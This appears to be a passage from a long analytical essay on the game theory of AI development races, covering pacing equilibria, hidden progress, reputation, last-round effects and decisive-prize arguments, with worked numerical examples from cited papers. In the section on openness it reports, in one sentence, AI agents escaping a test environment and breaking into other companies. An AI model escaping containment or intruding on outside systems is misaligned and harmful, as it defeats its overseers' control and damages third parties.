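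The threat is believable partly because the hazard in the model depends only on the more advanced firm. Once a rival has pulled ahead, a firm that races behind it adds no danger, and refusing to race would only lower its earnings (from 0.36 to 0.26 at a hazard of 0.8). If two reckless developers were more dangerous than one, retaliating would hurt the punisher more.

The leader is the firm that can reduce the danger by slowing down, so the threat also requires that the leader would rather keep racing. Suppose a leader on the threshold paces for 0.02 units of time before it races. The delay leaves it 0.01 units of capability lower, which costs it 2% of its profits from then on, but it avoids 0.02 units of time under the hazard. At a hazard of 0.8, that lowers its risk of disaster by about 1.6%, so the leader would rather race immediately. At 1.2, it lowers the risk by about 2.4%, so the leader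 would rather pace first.

Above the upper cutoff, a threat to race whatever happens is therefore no longer believable, but the firms no longer need it. This result is more hopeful than Barrett's because a player's gains from its own restraint differ between the two models. When the hazard is high enough, a leading AI firm benefits directly from holding back, as the industrial countries did from banning ozone-depleting chemicals.

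Between the cutoffs, the renegotiation objection applies to the grim trigger. Soon after a small breach, both firms would do better to return to pacing, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium does not rule out their agreeing to do so. The objection has less force against the pacing pattern, because its response to a breach is temporary. The firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and if the leader waits, both resume pacing. This resembles the punishment in which a culprit holds back while its victim gains.

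Even so, pacing works only if safety is not too far behind. In the example with a hazard of 0.8, two level firms already above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.10 units of time, or ten months on the scale above. If it would take longer, each firm would lose too much profit and face too much risk while it waited, so both race for ever. An industry that had already gone well beyond what safety research can handle might be unable to reach the pacing equilibrium, even if it could have kept to it earlier.

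The best equilibrium for the firms is not always the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that two very patient firms (*r* + λ below α) can take turns racing while the other waits. Both earn more this way than by pacing, but they accept a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

So far, we have assumed that each firm can see the other's capability at every moment. If new models instead stay hidden for a time L before release, a firm that starts racing builds a lead of (1 − *g*)L before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firm keeps that lead if the rival then races too.

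In the worked example, breaking away is worth

1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)].

With no lag, breaking away is worth the same as mutual racing. As the lag grows, its value approaches the payoff from racing against a firm that never responds. Pacing lasts only if breaking away is worth no more than 0.40. At a hazard of 0.8, this holds for lags up to about 0.35 units of time. After a lag that long, the firm that broke away has a lead that raises its profits by about 19% compared with a level race.

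| Hazard λ | Chance of disaster per year | Longest lag, in units of time | Longest lag, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7% | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 8% | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 9% | 0.35 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.61 | 5.3 |

The figures in years assume that a firm values a payoff two years away at half of one today. If the hazard, profit growth and discounting were all ten times faster, three years would shrink to less than four months, but the pattern would stay the same. Firms that see little danger need to detect breaches quickly, while above the upper cutoff pacing can survive any delay in detection. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

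This part of the model probably understates the value of openness, because it assumes that a hidden AI system creates no risk until its release. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment. If internal systems can cause a disaster, a long lag also exposes rivals to a danger they can't see.

### What the model leaves out

The model has only two firms. A third firm that kept racing would make restraint by the other two pointless, because the hazard depends on whoever is furthest ahead. Barrett's treaty models suggest that outsiders are likely. In a version where joining is voluntary but signatories always keep their word, only two of five countries sign when a pollution cut costs the country making it 4 and is worth 3 to every country. The other three keep polluting and still benefit from the signatories' cuts.

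Safety also advances at a fixed speed in the model, whatever the firms do. In reality, AI companies do much of the safety research themselves. A firm that slowed down could move staff to that research, raising *g* and making pacing easier to sustain. But each firm might leave that work to the other. A race could also slow safety research by drawing people away from it, and the threshold would fall further behind than the model predicts.

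The model also assumes that both firms agree on the hazard, which may be its least realistic assumption. Suppose one believes it is 0.3 and the other believes it is 0.8. The first expects 0.43 from a race and 0.40 from pacing, so it races however willing the other is to pace. The second then races too, although it thinks they would both be better off pacing. Whether an agreement between equal firms holds therefore depends on the firm that sees less danger. Published evidence about the risk could help sustain restraint if it persuaded that firm.

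### Would each stop if the other did?

The worked example also bears on the dispute over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a Stag Hunt, the game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does. If each firm had to choose once between pacing for ever and racing for ever, the payoffs at a hazard of 0.3 would form a Deadlock, in which both firms prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing. At 0.8 they would form a prisoner's dilemma, and at 1.2 a Stag Hunt. The game changes at the two cutoffs, so people may disagree about which game it is because they estimate the hazard differently.

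In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is a Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. By superintelligence they mean AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Advocates of a race assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that the same assumption makes the race extremely dangerous. A rival might go to war to prevent such an advantage, and a system able to defeat the most powerful armies would be catastrophic if its owners lost control of it. If both states understood this, each would prefer not to build superintelligence as long as the other didn't.

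Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. She grants that the companies are plainly racing and say so, but this shows only that they believe racing benefits them or that they expect others to race. Players in a Stag Hunt race for the second reason.

The stakes determine how much danger turns the race into a Stag Hunt. Suppose a state that builds superintelligence alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it does not. If its rival has stopped, the state does better to stop too when the chance of losing control exceeds W/(W + D). If a catastrophe would be as bad as victory would be good, that threshold is 50%. If a catastrophe would be 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%.

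Even then, each side needs confidence in the other. In the example with a hazard of 1.2, a firm making a single permanent choice would pace only if it thought its rival was at least 72% likely to do the same. At a hazard of 2, the threshold would be about 30%. Firms that can watch each other and change course could start with less confidence.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how doubt can defeat a common interest. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, leading either to a loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it builds. Katzke and Futerman therefore emphasise verification and promises to hold back if the other side does.

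The Stag Hunt reading is convincing for players who believe the danger is high and that their rivals believe it too. It does not settle how AI companies will behave, because the threshold depends on their private gains and their own estimates of the risk. If a company sees less danger, reassurance that its rivals will hold back is not enough, and its restraint again depends on punishment.

### Punishments other than racing

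One way to punish a reckless developer without anyone else having to speed up is to cut off its access to shared technology. In the pact Stafford and Trager propose, a leading state passes on an older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the lagging state stays out of the race to transformative AI. The leader can end this arrangement by itself. It may not have to send anything, since Stafford and Trager count refraining from export controls as a form of sharing.

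Any breach also restarts the race, so losing access to the leader's technology is only part of the punishment. The punishment also reduces safety. In the model, the laggard runs no risk of accidents with technology that the leader has already tested. Once sharing stops, the laggard has to do its own research, and its accidents can harm both states. The pact can also be limited to a narrow range of gaps between leader and laggard. In one numerical example, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind, but not when it is one or three behind.

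Exclusion from chips or markets is a penalty more separate from racing itself. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade between members and non-members. Barrett credits the threat of these sanctions with deterring countries from staying outside the treaty and helping to enforce it among members. A country that imposes trade sanctions gives up some trade but does not have to damage the ozone layer to punish others.

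A government that controls the supply of advanced AI chips could refuse them to a company that broke a safety agreement. The cost would fall mainly on chip makers and the excluded company's customers. Rival developers would find it hard to organise such a refusal themselves, because competition law restricts joint boycotts. The threat would be weak against a company with a large stock of chips or another supplier. A government might also hesitate to use it against one of its own leading companies if it feared falling behind another country.

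States could also threaten sabotage. Fudenberg and Koh mention *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang outline how threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Sabotage slows the reckless side instead of speeding up the punisher, so the threat could remain believable at levels of danger where a threat to race would not.

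Attacking a rival to stop it from racing ahead risks war. Katzke and Futerman expect that a state might attack a rival's data centres and chip factories with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the conflict limited. They also cite a war game in which states behind in the race regularly turned to military conflict. The attacker would have to act before the rival finished its project and might not know how close the rival was, so it could start a war over a false alarm.

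States may also sabotage each other when neither has broken an agreement. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models a single encounter between the United States and China. In the model, economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. A threat of sabotage can sustain restraint only if each state expects the other to spare its data centres while it keeps to the agreement.

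## How reputation disciplines a firm in theory

Customers can punish a careless developer by buying from someone else. Economists have found two reasons why the threat of losing customers might keep a self-interested firm careful. First, the firm may charge extra for quality and stand to lose that income if customers catch it cheating. Second, people may not know whether a firm is principled, so an unprincipled firm gains by behaving as a principled one would.

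### The price of a good name

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked what would make a seller keep a promise about quality if no court enforced it. They assumed that managers care only about money and that customers can't judge quality before they buy. They also assumed that customers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them.

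The threat of losing customers deters a firm from cheating only if its price stays above cost. In a fully competitive market, the price of a carefully made product just covers its cost, so a firm that loses its customers gives up no profit. Klein and Leffler liken the amount customers pay above cost to "protection money" for honest dealing.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated the smallest premium that works. Let s be what a firm saves per customer by cheating for one period, m the premium it earns in each period, and r the interest rate. A firm that cheats gains s now and loses m in every later period, which is worth m/r today. It stays honest if

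m/r ≥ s, or m ≥ rs.

Suppose a developer sells an AI system to hospitals. Each user costs it $100 a year with thorough testing and $60 without, and the interest rate is 10%. Skipping the tests saves $40 but puts future profit at risk. To make that profit worth at least $40, the developer must charge a premium of at least $4 over the cost with testing, for a price of at least $104. At $103, the future profit is worth only $30, and a hospital that understood this would not believe the developer's promises. The calculation is the same as for grim trigger, except that customers do the punishing instead of a rival.

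A price above cost should attract new firms, but they can't win customers by charging less, because customers would take the lower price as a sign of low quality. Klein and Leffler argue that firms compete instead by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as a logo or advertising, and that this spending acts as collateral. Assets that could be sold to another firm don't serve this purpose, so a data centre full of standard chips is a weaker guarantee of honesty than an equally expensive brand.

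In Shapiro's model, a new firm must also build a reputation by first selling careful work at the price of careless work. In the example, it would lose $40 per user in its first year and then earn that back at $4 a year. The published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro 1983), therefore describes the premium as compensation for investing in a reputation.

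Growth makes a good reputation more valuable. If the developer's user numbers rose by 5% a year, a premium of about $1.90 would be enough to deter cheating. That should help restrain fast-growing AI companies, although Klein and Leffler add that an inflow of new customers who don't know about past cheating raises the required premium. Minimum standards also help. If the law required $25 worth of the $40 of tests and inspectors enforced it, cheating would save only $15 and the required premium would fall to $1.50.

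### Where the premium stops working

The analysis so far assumes that customers discover any cheating within a year. Shapiro also considers slow discovery and qualities, such as safety features, that are hard to judge even after purchase. His formulas give these premiums for the hospital system.

| When customers discover skipped tests | Smallest premium per user per year |
|---|---|
| After 1 year | $4 |
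| After 5 years | $24 |
| After 10 years | $64 |
| 10% chance each year | $40 |
| 1% chance each year | $400 |

Few hospitals would pay $500 a year for a system that costs $100 to supply. False alarms add to the problem, because careful developers also have accidents and lose customers over them. If customers leave after any accident, and careful developers have an accident in 1% of years and careless developers in 3%, the premium has to be $220.

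Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concludes that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards quality late. Rogerson (1983) is more hopeful, concluding in *Reputation and Product Quality* that even when customers judge quality poorly, better firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But a hospital may never learn that its AI system narrowly avoided a disaster, and would then have no reason to be dissatisfied.

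Customers also have little reason to pay for safety that protects other people. Klein and Leffler note that the price needed to guarantee quality may exceed what the quality is worth to buyers, who then choose the basic product. Suppose the tests mainly stop criminals from using the AI system to attack other organisations, and are worth $10 to the hospital and $500 to everyone else. The hospital will not pay $44 more for them. It also will not leave if it learns that the developer skipped them, unless it objects on moral grounds. Courts and governments can make the developer pay for harm to outsiders, but that pressure comes from the law rather than from reputation.

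A firm that may soon leave the market has less to protect. If the developer has a 20% chance each year of closing, the required premium rises from $4 to $15, and at 50% to $48. Klein and Leffler show that no premium is enough if everyone knows which year will be the firm's last.

The worst accidents raise a different problem, because a firm can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could spend $2 billion on tests that cut the chance of a $1 trillion accident by one percentage point. The tests would prevent $10 billion of expected damage. But if the accident would bankrupt the developer, the tests protect only $1 billion of its own expected value, so it skips them. The penalty has this ceiling however harshly markets punish misconduct, so an accident ten times worse would give the developer no more reason to take care.

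### When customers blame the whole industry

Reputation also depends on customers knowing which firm made a product. Klein and Leffler point out that when customers don't know, one firm's bad quality reduces future sales for every firm in the industry.

Suppose five equal developers supply the hospital system under a common label. Hospitals pay $104 if all five were careful last year, and $8.80 less for each one that was not. A developer that permanently stops testing saves $40 a year per user, which is worth $440 today. The lower price costs it only $88, and costs each of the other four $88 as well. If hospitals could identify the careless developer and cut the price for that developer alone, it would lose $440, which would cancel out the saving.

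Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) examines how such a shared reputation changes over time. A group's reputation combines the records of its members, which outsiders see only imperfectly. Outsiders therefore judge each member partly by what the group did in the past. Someone who joins a distrusted group has less to gain from behaving well, so the distrust can last after the people who caused it have left. For example, customers might give an AI company founded after an industry scandal little credit for being careful, and the company might then take less care.

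### Imitating a principled firm

The second explanation does not depend on a price premium. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) considers a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. If a competitor enters, the store can give way or start a price war. In that town, a price war costs the store more than giving way. If everyone knows this, and knows how many towns there are, a threat to fight is not credible.

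Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the store is tough, meaning that it benefits from price wars. In their example, a competitor gains half a unit if the store gives way and loses half a unit if it fights. With a single town, the competitor would stay out only if it thought a fight was at least 50% likely. But with many towns, a 10% chance that the store is tough keeps out all but the last three competitors.

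An ordinary store would fight early competitors because giving way even once would show every later competitor that it doesn't always fight. Competitors expect this and stay away. The more towns still to come, the less competitors need to doubt that the store is ordinary. With ten towns left, a 1 in 1,000 chance that it always fights is enough to keep them away. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) explores many of the same issues in models with more institutional detail.

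The same reasoning can support cooperation. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues assumed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that one player sees a small chance that the other can only play Tit for Tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. A self-interested player then imitates Tit for Tat for most of the game, since a single unprovoked defection would reveal that it can play other strategies. The imitation can continue even if the opponent has seen through it, as long as the imitator isn't sure of that, and both players then gain by keeping up the pretence.

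However, the effect of doubt depends on what the players are unsure about. If the only suspicion is that a player might enjoy mutual cooperation, both players must suspect this of each other for cooperation to be possible, and even then it is not guaranteed.

An AI company with no commitment to safety might therefore delay a risky model so that customers and staff continue to think it may be principled. The restraint is real, but it makes a clean record hard to interpret. In Kreps and Wilson's model, competitors learn nothing from an early price war, because both types of store would have fought. Similarly, outsiders learn little about a company's principles from years of caution that served its interests, and more when caution goes against those interests.

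A reputation for toughness can also prolong a conflict. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the store and a single competitor are each unsure how tough the other is. Both may fight on, hoping the other will give in first, even if they are almost certain to lose money in the short run. AI companies that each wanted to be known for never backing down could keep racing for the same reason.

### Why reputations wear away

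The chain store's competitors can see exactly what it does. But in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that a long-lived player whose conduct others see only through noisy signals can't permanently keep a reputation for behavior that would not be an equilibrium of a single encounter. A developer in that position whose best choice in a single encounter is haste would eventually lose its reputation for care.

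Suppose customers believe that a developer is either always careful, with a 10% chance of an accident each year, or always hasty, with a 40% chance. If they are 50% sure that it is careful, one accident lowers their confidence to 20%. If they are 99% sure, one accident lowers it only to 96%. A well-trusted developer therefore loses almost no trust over a small lapse and is tempted to allow one. But if it keeps allowing lapses, it will have accidents more often than a careful developer would, and customers will gradually learn that it is not careful.

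Fudenberg and Levine showed that a patient enough player can expect, at the start of the game, to earn on average almost as much as if it could publicly bind itself to good conduct. Cripps and colleagues do not dispute this but show that the advantage is temporary, though it may take a long time to disappear.

A reputation can last if others see conduct perfectly, because one lapse would then reveal the player's type. It can also last if doubt about the type keeps being renewed. A change of chief executive or owner could renew that doubt at an AI company, giving customers a reason to take new evidence seriously.

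### A rival that might never stop

In a dangerous race, the most important uncertainty may be whether a rival is reckless. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this in a second model in *Racing to Ruin*, separate from their model of pacing. Two firms advance at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. The risk of disaster lasts until both have stopped, after which they keep earning from what they have built.

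One analysis of trust covers a case where the danger is high enough that each firm would rather stop if the other did. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, they stop at once, because the first to stop can rely on the other to follow.

Fudenberg and Koh then add two complications. News of a stop arrives after a random delay, and each firm fears that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. In their numerical example, if firms discount the future at 10% a year, the hazard amounts to a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing. The values below also assume an average delay of two years and are given as multiples of a firm's current annual profit.

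| The firm's plan | What a rational rival does | Value if the rival is rational | Value if the rival never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on an agreed date | Stops on the same date | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stops on the agreed date | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Stop first | Stops on seeing the firm stop | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Never stop | Never stops | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If a firm stops but its rival never does, the firm loses about 0.4, because it falls behind while the danger continues. If the rival is rational, stopping on the agreed date is worth about 4.5 more than waiting for proof. So a firm will keep to the date if it thinks its rival is at least 9% likely to be rational. Stopping first is worth only about 2.1 more than racing forever, so a firm will stop first only if it thinks that likelihood is at least 17%.

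These thresholds divide trust into three ranges. Below 9%, neither firm stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms stop immediately in one equilibrium and never stop in another. Neither is willing to stop first, so the outcome depends on whether each expects the other to stop. Above 17%, a firm would stop first if its rival seemed likely to hold out. Two rational firms might still race forever, but the chance is capped, at about 4% if each thinks the other is 50% likely to be rational.

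In the pacing model, detecting a breach sooner always made restraint easier. Here, faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Each firm therefore has less reason to stop on the agreed date, and if both wait for proof, neither stops.

Suppose each firm thinks the other is about 8% likely to be rational. With an average delay of three years, waiting for proof isn't worthwhile, and an agreement to stop immediately can hold. If better monitoring cuts the delay to one year, both firms prefer to wait, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If the delay falls to six months, going first becomes worthwhile and disaster is no longer certain. The outcome changes at delays of about 28 months and 7 months.

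The recovery is only partial. With a six-month delay, the upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is still about 90%, and instant detection lowers it only to 30%. When trust is below about 5%, even instant detection doesn't help.

Modest improvements in monitoring can backfire when rivals barely trust each other. This is a weak argument against inspections, because faster detection first eliminates early stopping and then restores it, and in the example this happens only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. The required trust is this low only because the danger is so extreme. If the chance of disaster were 45% a year instead of 63%, with the same two-year delay, disaster would be certain whenever trust was below about 38%. A company that cultivates an image of never backing down may therefore frighten its rivals out of stopping, even if it would itself have stopped.

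The model also assumes that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh discuss a variant in which the risk remains after both firms stop, so that each further advance only adds to it. A firm then stops when the growth in profit from continuing is no greater than

(rate at which the hazard is rising) / (discount rate + current hazard).

Suppose the discount rate is 0.1, continuing raises profit by 10% a year, and the hazard rises by 0.05 a year. At a hazard of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.25, so the firm stops. At a hazard of 0.9, it is 0.05, so the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because a firm that already expects a disaster has little future income to protect.

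## Last rounds and winner-take-all moments

Retaliation and lost reputation both threaten a developer's future income. If a single release could settle the race for good, its developer would have little to fear from either, because no rival or customer could hurt it afterwards. The argument that such a moment removes restraint starts with games in which the players know which round is the last.

### How a known ending undoes cooperation

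If two developers with the payoffs used so far know that each will release exactly ten models, both will rush every release. They rush in the tenth round because nothing comes after it. Care in the ninth round can't change what happens in the tenth, so they rush in the ninth too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round back to the first. Each developer earns 10 points in total, before discounting, instead of the 30 that ten rounds of care would have brought. Both would still rush every release if there were a thousand rounds or if they were perfectly patient.

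The argument fails if nobody knows which round is the last, because the developers then always have a future to protect. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies this idea to a race between two countries. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In each round, the countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. AGI may arrive in any round, and its arrival ends the game. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to reach AGI first, but if either country is accelerating when AGI arrives, the danger lowers both countries' payoffs.

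Suppose AGI is worth 100 points to the first country and 20 to the other, and a country that holds back alone has a 25% chance of being first. Until AGI arrives, each country gets the usual 3, 5, 0 or 1 points per round. Abraham and colleagues' condition for the grim trigger then gives these results.

| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Smallest shared cost at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
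| 10% | None needed |
| 30% | 4 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 100% | 20 |

If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the countries expect so many more rounds that restraint holds even if acceleration carries no danger. If AGI is certain to arrive in the current round, they interact only once, and only a large shared danger can stop them from accelerating. The model assumes that accelerating does not make AGI arrive sooner. If it did, a country that accelerated would also shorten the time left to punish it, and restraint would be harder to sustain.

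Cooperation doesn't always unravel, even when both countries know which round is the last. If the shared cost in this example is above 20, the last round is a Stag Hunt, so both countries can hold back in that round and in every round before it.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, found a more general exception. If the stage game has several equilibria, and the players do better in some than in others, they can reward or punish earlier play by choosing among them in the last round. Suppose the two developers could also fight an all-out commercial war. Mutual war costs each of them 2 points a round, a developer that doesn't fight back loses 3, and attacking a rival that isn't fighting earns nothing. Mutual war is then an equilibrium of the stage game, as is mutual haste. In a game of two rounds, the developers can expect haste in the second round if both were careful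 in the first, and war if either was not. A developer that rushes in the first round gains 2 points but loses 3 in the second, which are worth 2.7 today at a discount factor of 0.9. So both take care in the first round, although they still rush in the last. The threat is open to renegotiation, because after a breach both developers would do better with haste than with war.

Doubt about a rival's motives can also delay the unravelling, but the chance of facing a Tit for Tat player has to be larger as the end approaches. Suppose the rival either plays Tit for Tat or always rushes. With ten rounds left, a developer does better to start out careful than to rush throughout if it thinks Tit for Tat is at least 9% likely. With two rounds left, the threshold is 38%. Restraint that depends on such doubt therefore tends to break down shortly before the end, which is a serious weakness if the last round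 is the most dangerous one. People in experiments with known endings also tend to stop cooperating at that point.

### When one release matters more than the rest

Players may also be tempted to cheat before the last round if one round offers an unusually large gain. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, explained why cartels might compete harder when business is good. In their model, demand varies at random from one period to the next. A boom increases what a member can gain by undercutting the others today, but it doesn't change future demand, which determines the size of the punishment. The temptation to cheat is therefore greatest when demand is highest. The cartel can survive if its members lower the agreed price during a boom until cheating is no longer profitable.

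In the developers' game, a developer that breaches gains 2 points now and loses 18 later, at a discount factor of 0.9. If all the payoffs in one round were k times their usual size, a breach in that round would gain 2k points, so restraint would hold until the round was nine times as valuable as the others. At a discount factor of 0.6, the later loss is only 3 points, and restraint would fail in a round just over one and a half times as valuable as the others. Developers that couldn't keep to full testing before an unusually valuable release might still keep to a weaker standard, as the cartel does with its lower price.

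Steady growth has the opposite effect. If the stakes rise by 5% every round, a discount factor of 0.9 works like one of 0.945, and the later loss nearly doubles to about 34 points. AI companies that expect their best years to be ahead have more reason to avoid cutting corners than companies that expect their next release to be their most valuable.

A decisive lead would also change who could enforce a promise afterwards. Powell (2006) studied this problem between states in *War as a Commitment Problem*. A state that is losing power can fight while it is still strong or accept a promise of benefits later. The rising state has good reason to make that promise, but also to break it once it is the stronger side. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, the rising state is certain to want to break its promise, so the declining state foresees this and fights before it loses its strength.

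Suppose a rising state and a declining state share a benefit worth 1 a year, or 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. If the declining state fights today, it can secure a share worth 6 after subtracting its losses from war. If it waits a year to fight, it can secure only 2. The rising state can credibly offer at most all of this year's benefit and then just enough to prevent a war next year, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. So the declining state fights, although a binding agreement could have left both better off. If fighting a year later would still secure 5.7, the same kind of offer would be worth about 6.1, and the declining state would accept it.

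*Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation that models shifts in power lasting many periods, finds that even relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war. However, *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that when states have complete information, shifts in power never lead to war if the states can negotiate over what makes them powerful. For instance, a rising state might accept a demilitarised zone or give up a weapons programme. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on computing power that took effect before anyone was far ahead, which would be much more credible than a promise to share the winnings afterwards.

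### How small a chance of victory is enough

Suppose a single breach could win a decisive prize. At a discount factor of 0.9, permanent care is worth 30 points. A breach followed by mutual haste is worth 14, of which 5 come in the first round and 9 later. If the breach also has a probability q of winning a prize worth another 200 today, it pays when

14 + 200q > 30,

or when q is above 8%. A developer with a 10% chance of the prize expects 34 points from a breach, so it breaks away.

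Suppose haste also causes, with probability d, a disaster that wipes out everything the developer would have earned, including its gain in the first round. The breach is then worth 34(1 − d), and restraint is again the better choice if d is above 4/34, or about 12%.

These figures assume that only a developer that breaks away can win the prize, that it gets one chance to do so, and that careful developers run no risk of disaster. They also assume that a developer loses only income in a disaster. If its managers would give up a further 200 points to avoid a disaster, perhaps because it might kill them, a 1.7% chance of disaster is enough to deter the breach.

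The prize also makes each developer more afraid of the other, so even a prize too small to tempt anyone directly can make restraint fragile. Suppose a developer that breaks away alone has a 5% chance of winning, which is too low to justify breaking away if its rival stays careful. If both break away in the same round, each has a 2.5% chance. A developer then does better to break away if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so in this round. Without the prize, it would have to be 94% sure.

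Patience sustains restraint in ordinary repeated games, but it hardly helps here. At a discount factor of 0.9, a prize of 200 is equivalent to 20 points a round for ever. If the prize is a permanent income like this, more patient developers also value it more. At a discount factor of 0.99, restraint is worth 300, the breach without the prize is worth 104, and the prize is worth 2,000, so the breach is worth more than restraint once q is above 9.8%. That threshold never rises above 10%, however patient the developers are.

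### The case that a decisive lead ends the game

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that AI offers such a prize in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He points to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 people and killed tens of thousands of Iraqi soldiers. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years, or even months if progress were fast enough, could then be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks the leader could even destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched.

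Aschenbrenner concludes that an arms control treaty for AI would be extremely unstable, at least around the arrival of superintelligence. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s was stable because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could have gained much by secretly building more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be unstable, because the first state to build a few could dominate the others. He expects an AI treaty to have the same weakness, since a secret crash programme could make a cheat too powerful to punish. He would rather the United States and its allies built a lead of about two years, spent part of it on safety, and offered China a deal once it was clear who would win. Powell's argument is a reason to doubt the last step. China would have to trust a promise from a country that no longer needed to keep it, and might prefer to attack American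 data centres while it still could. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives for such attacks.

Some economic models, such as the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), assume that a single event decides the race. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's enmity, e, measures how much it minds losing to another team, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it would mind a disaster).

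Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2 and the chance is 80%. If the enmity between two teams is 0.5, they take full care. Even in a race that happens once, some care survives because the winner suffers from its own disaster. But no team can punish another for haste, because they never meet again.

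Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that once a market passes a critical size, firms keep racing to build AGI even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a disaster that costs every firm 100, whoever builds AGI. A firm that stays out expects to lose 30. If it enters and has a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 50 when no disaster happens, it expects to lose 23, so it enters even though it would prefer that nobody raced.

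*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe shared by every player cancels out when each one compares waiting with deploying, so they race no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

Repeated play might make matters worse. Root adds three complications to the single encounter between the United States and China: "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the option of striking first. Each increases instability. Repeated play plausibly does so because a state that gains ground in one round enters the next stronger, so an early advantage is more valuable when there are more rounds.

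### The case that the game goes on

These static models assume the point in dispute, that the race has one winner and nothing follows. AI development so far has come in many steps, and rivals can see a good number of them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, like Axelrod, advised splitting a large bargain into small steps. If two people each promise a million dollars to charity on condition that the other gives the same, they can pay in instalments, so that neither risks more than one instalment at a time.

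The same approach can preserve restraint when there is a decisive prize. Suppose a developer reaches its 10% chance of winning the 200 points in five steps of two percentage points each. A breach is worth 18 points if its rival responds after one step, about 26 after two and about 33 after three. Restraint is worth 30, so the developer does better to hold back if its rival responds within two steps. But this protection fails if the developer can hide several steps.

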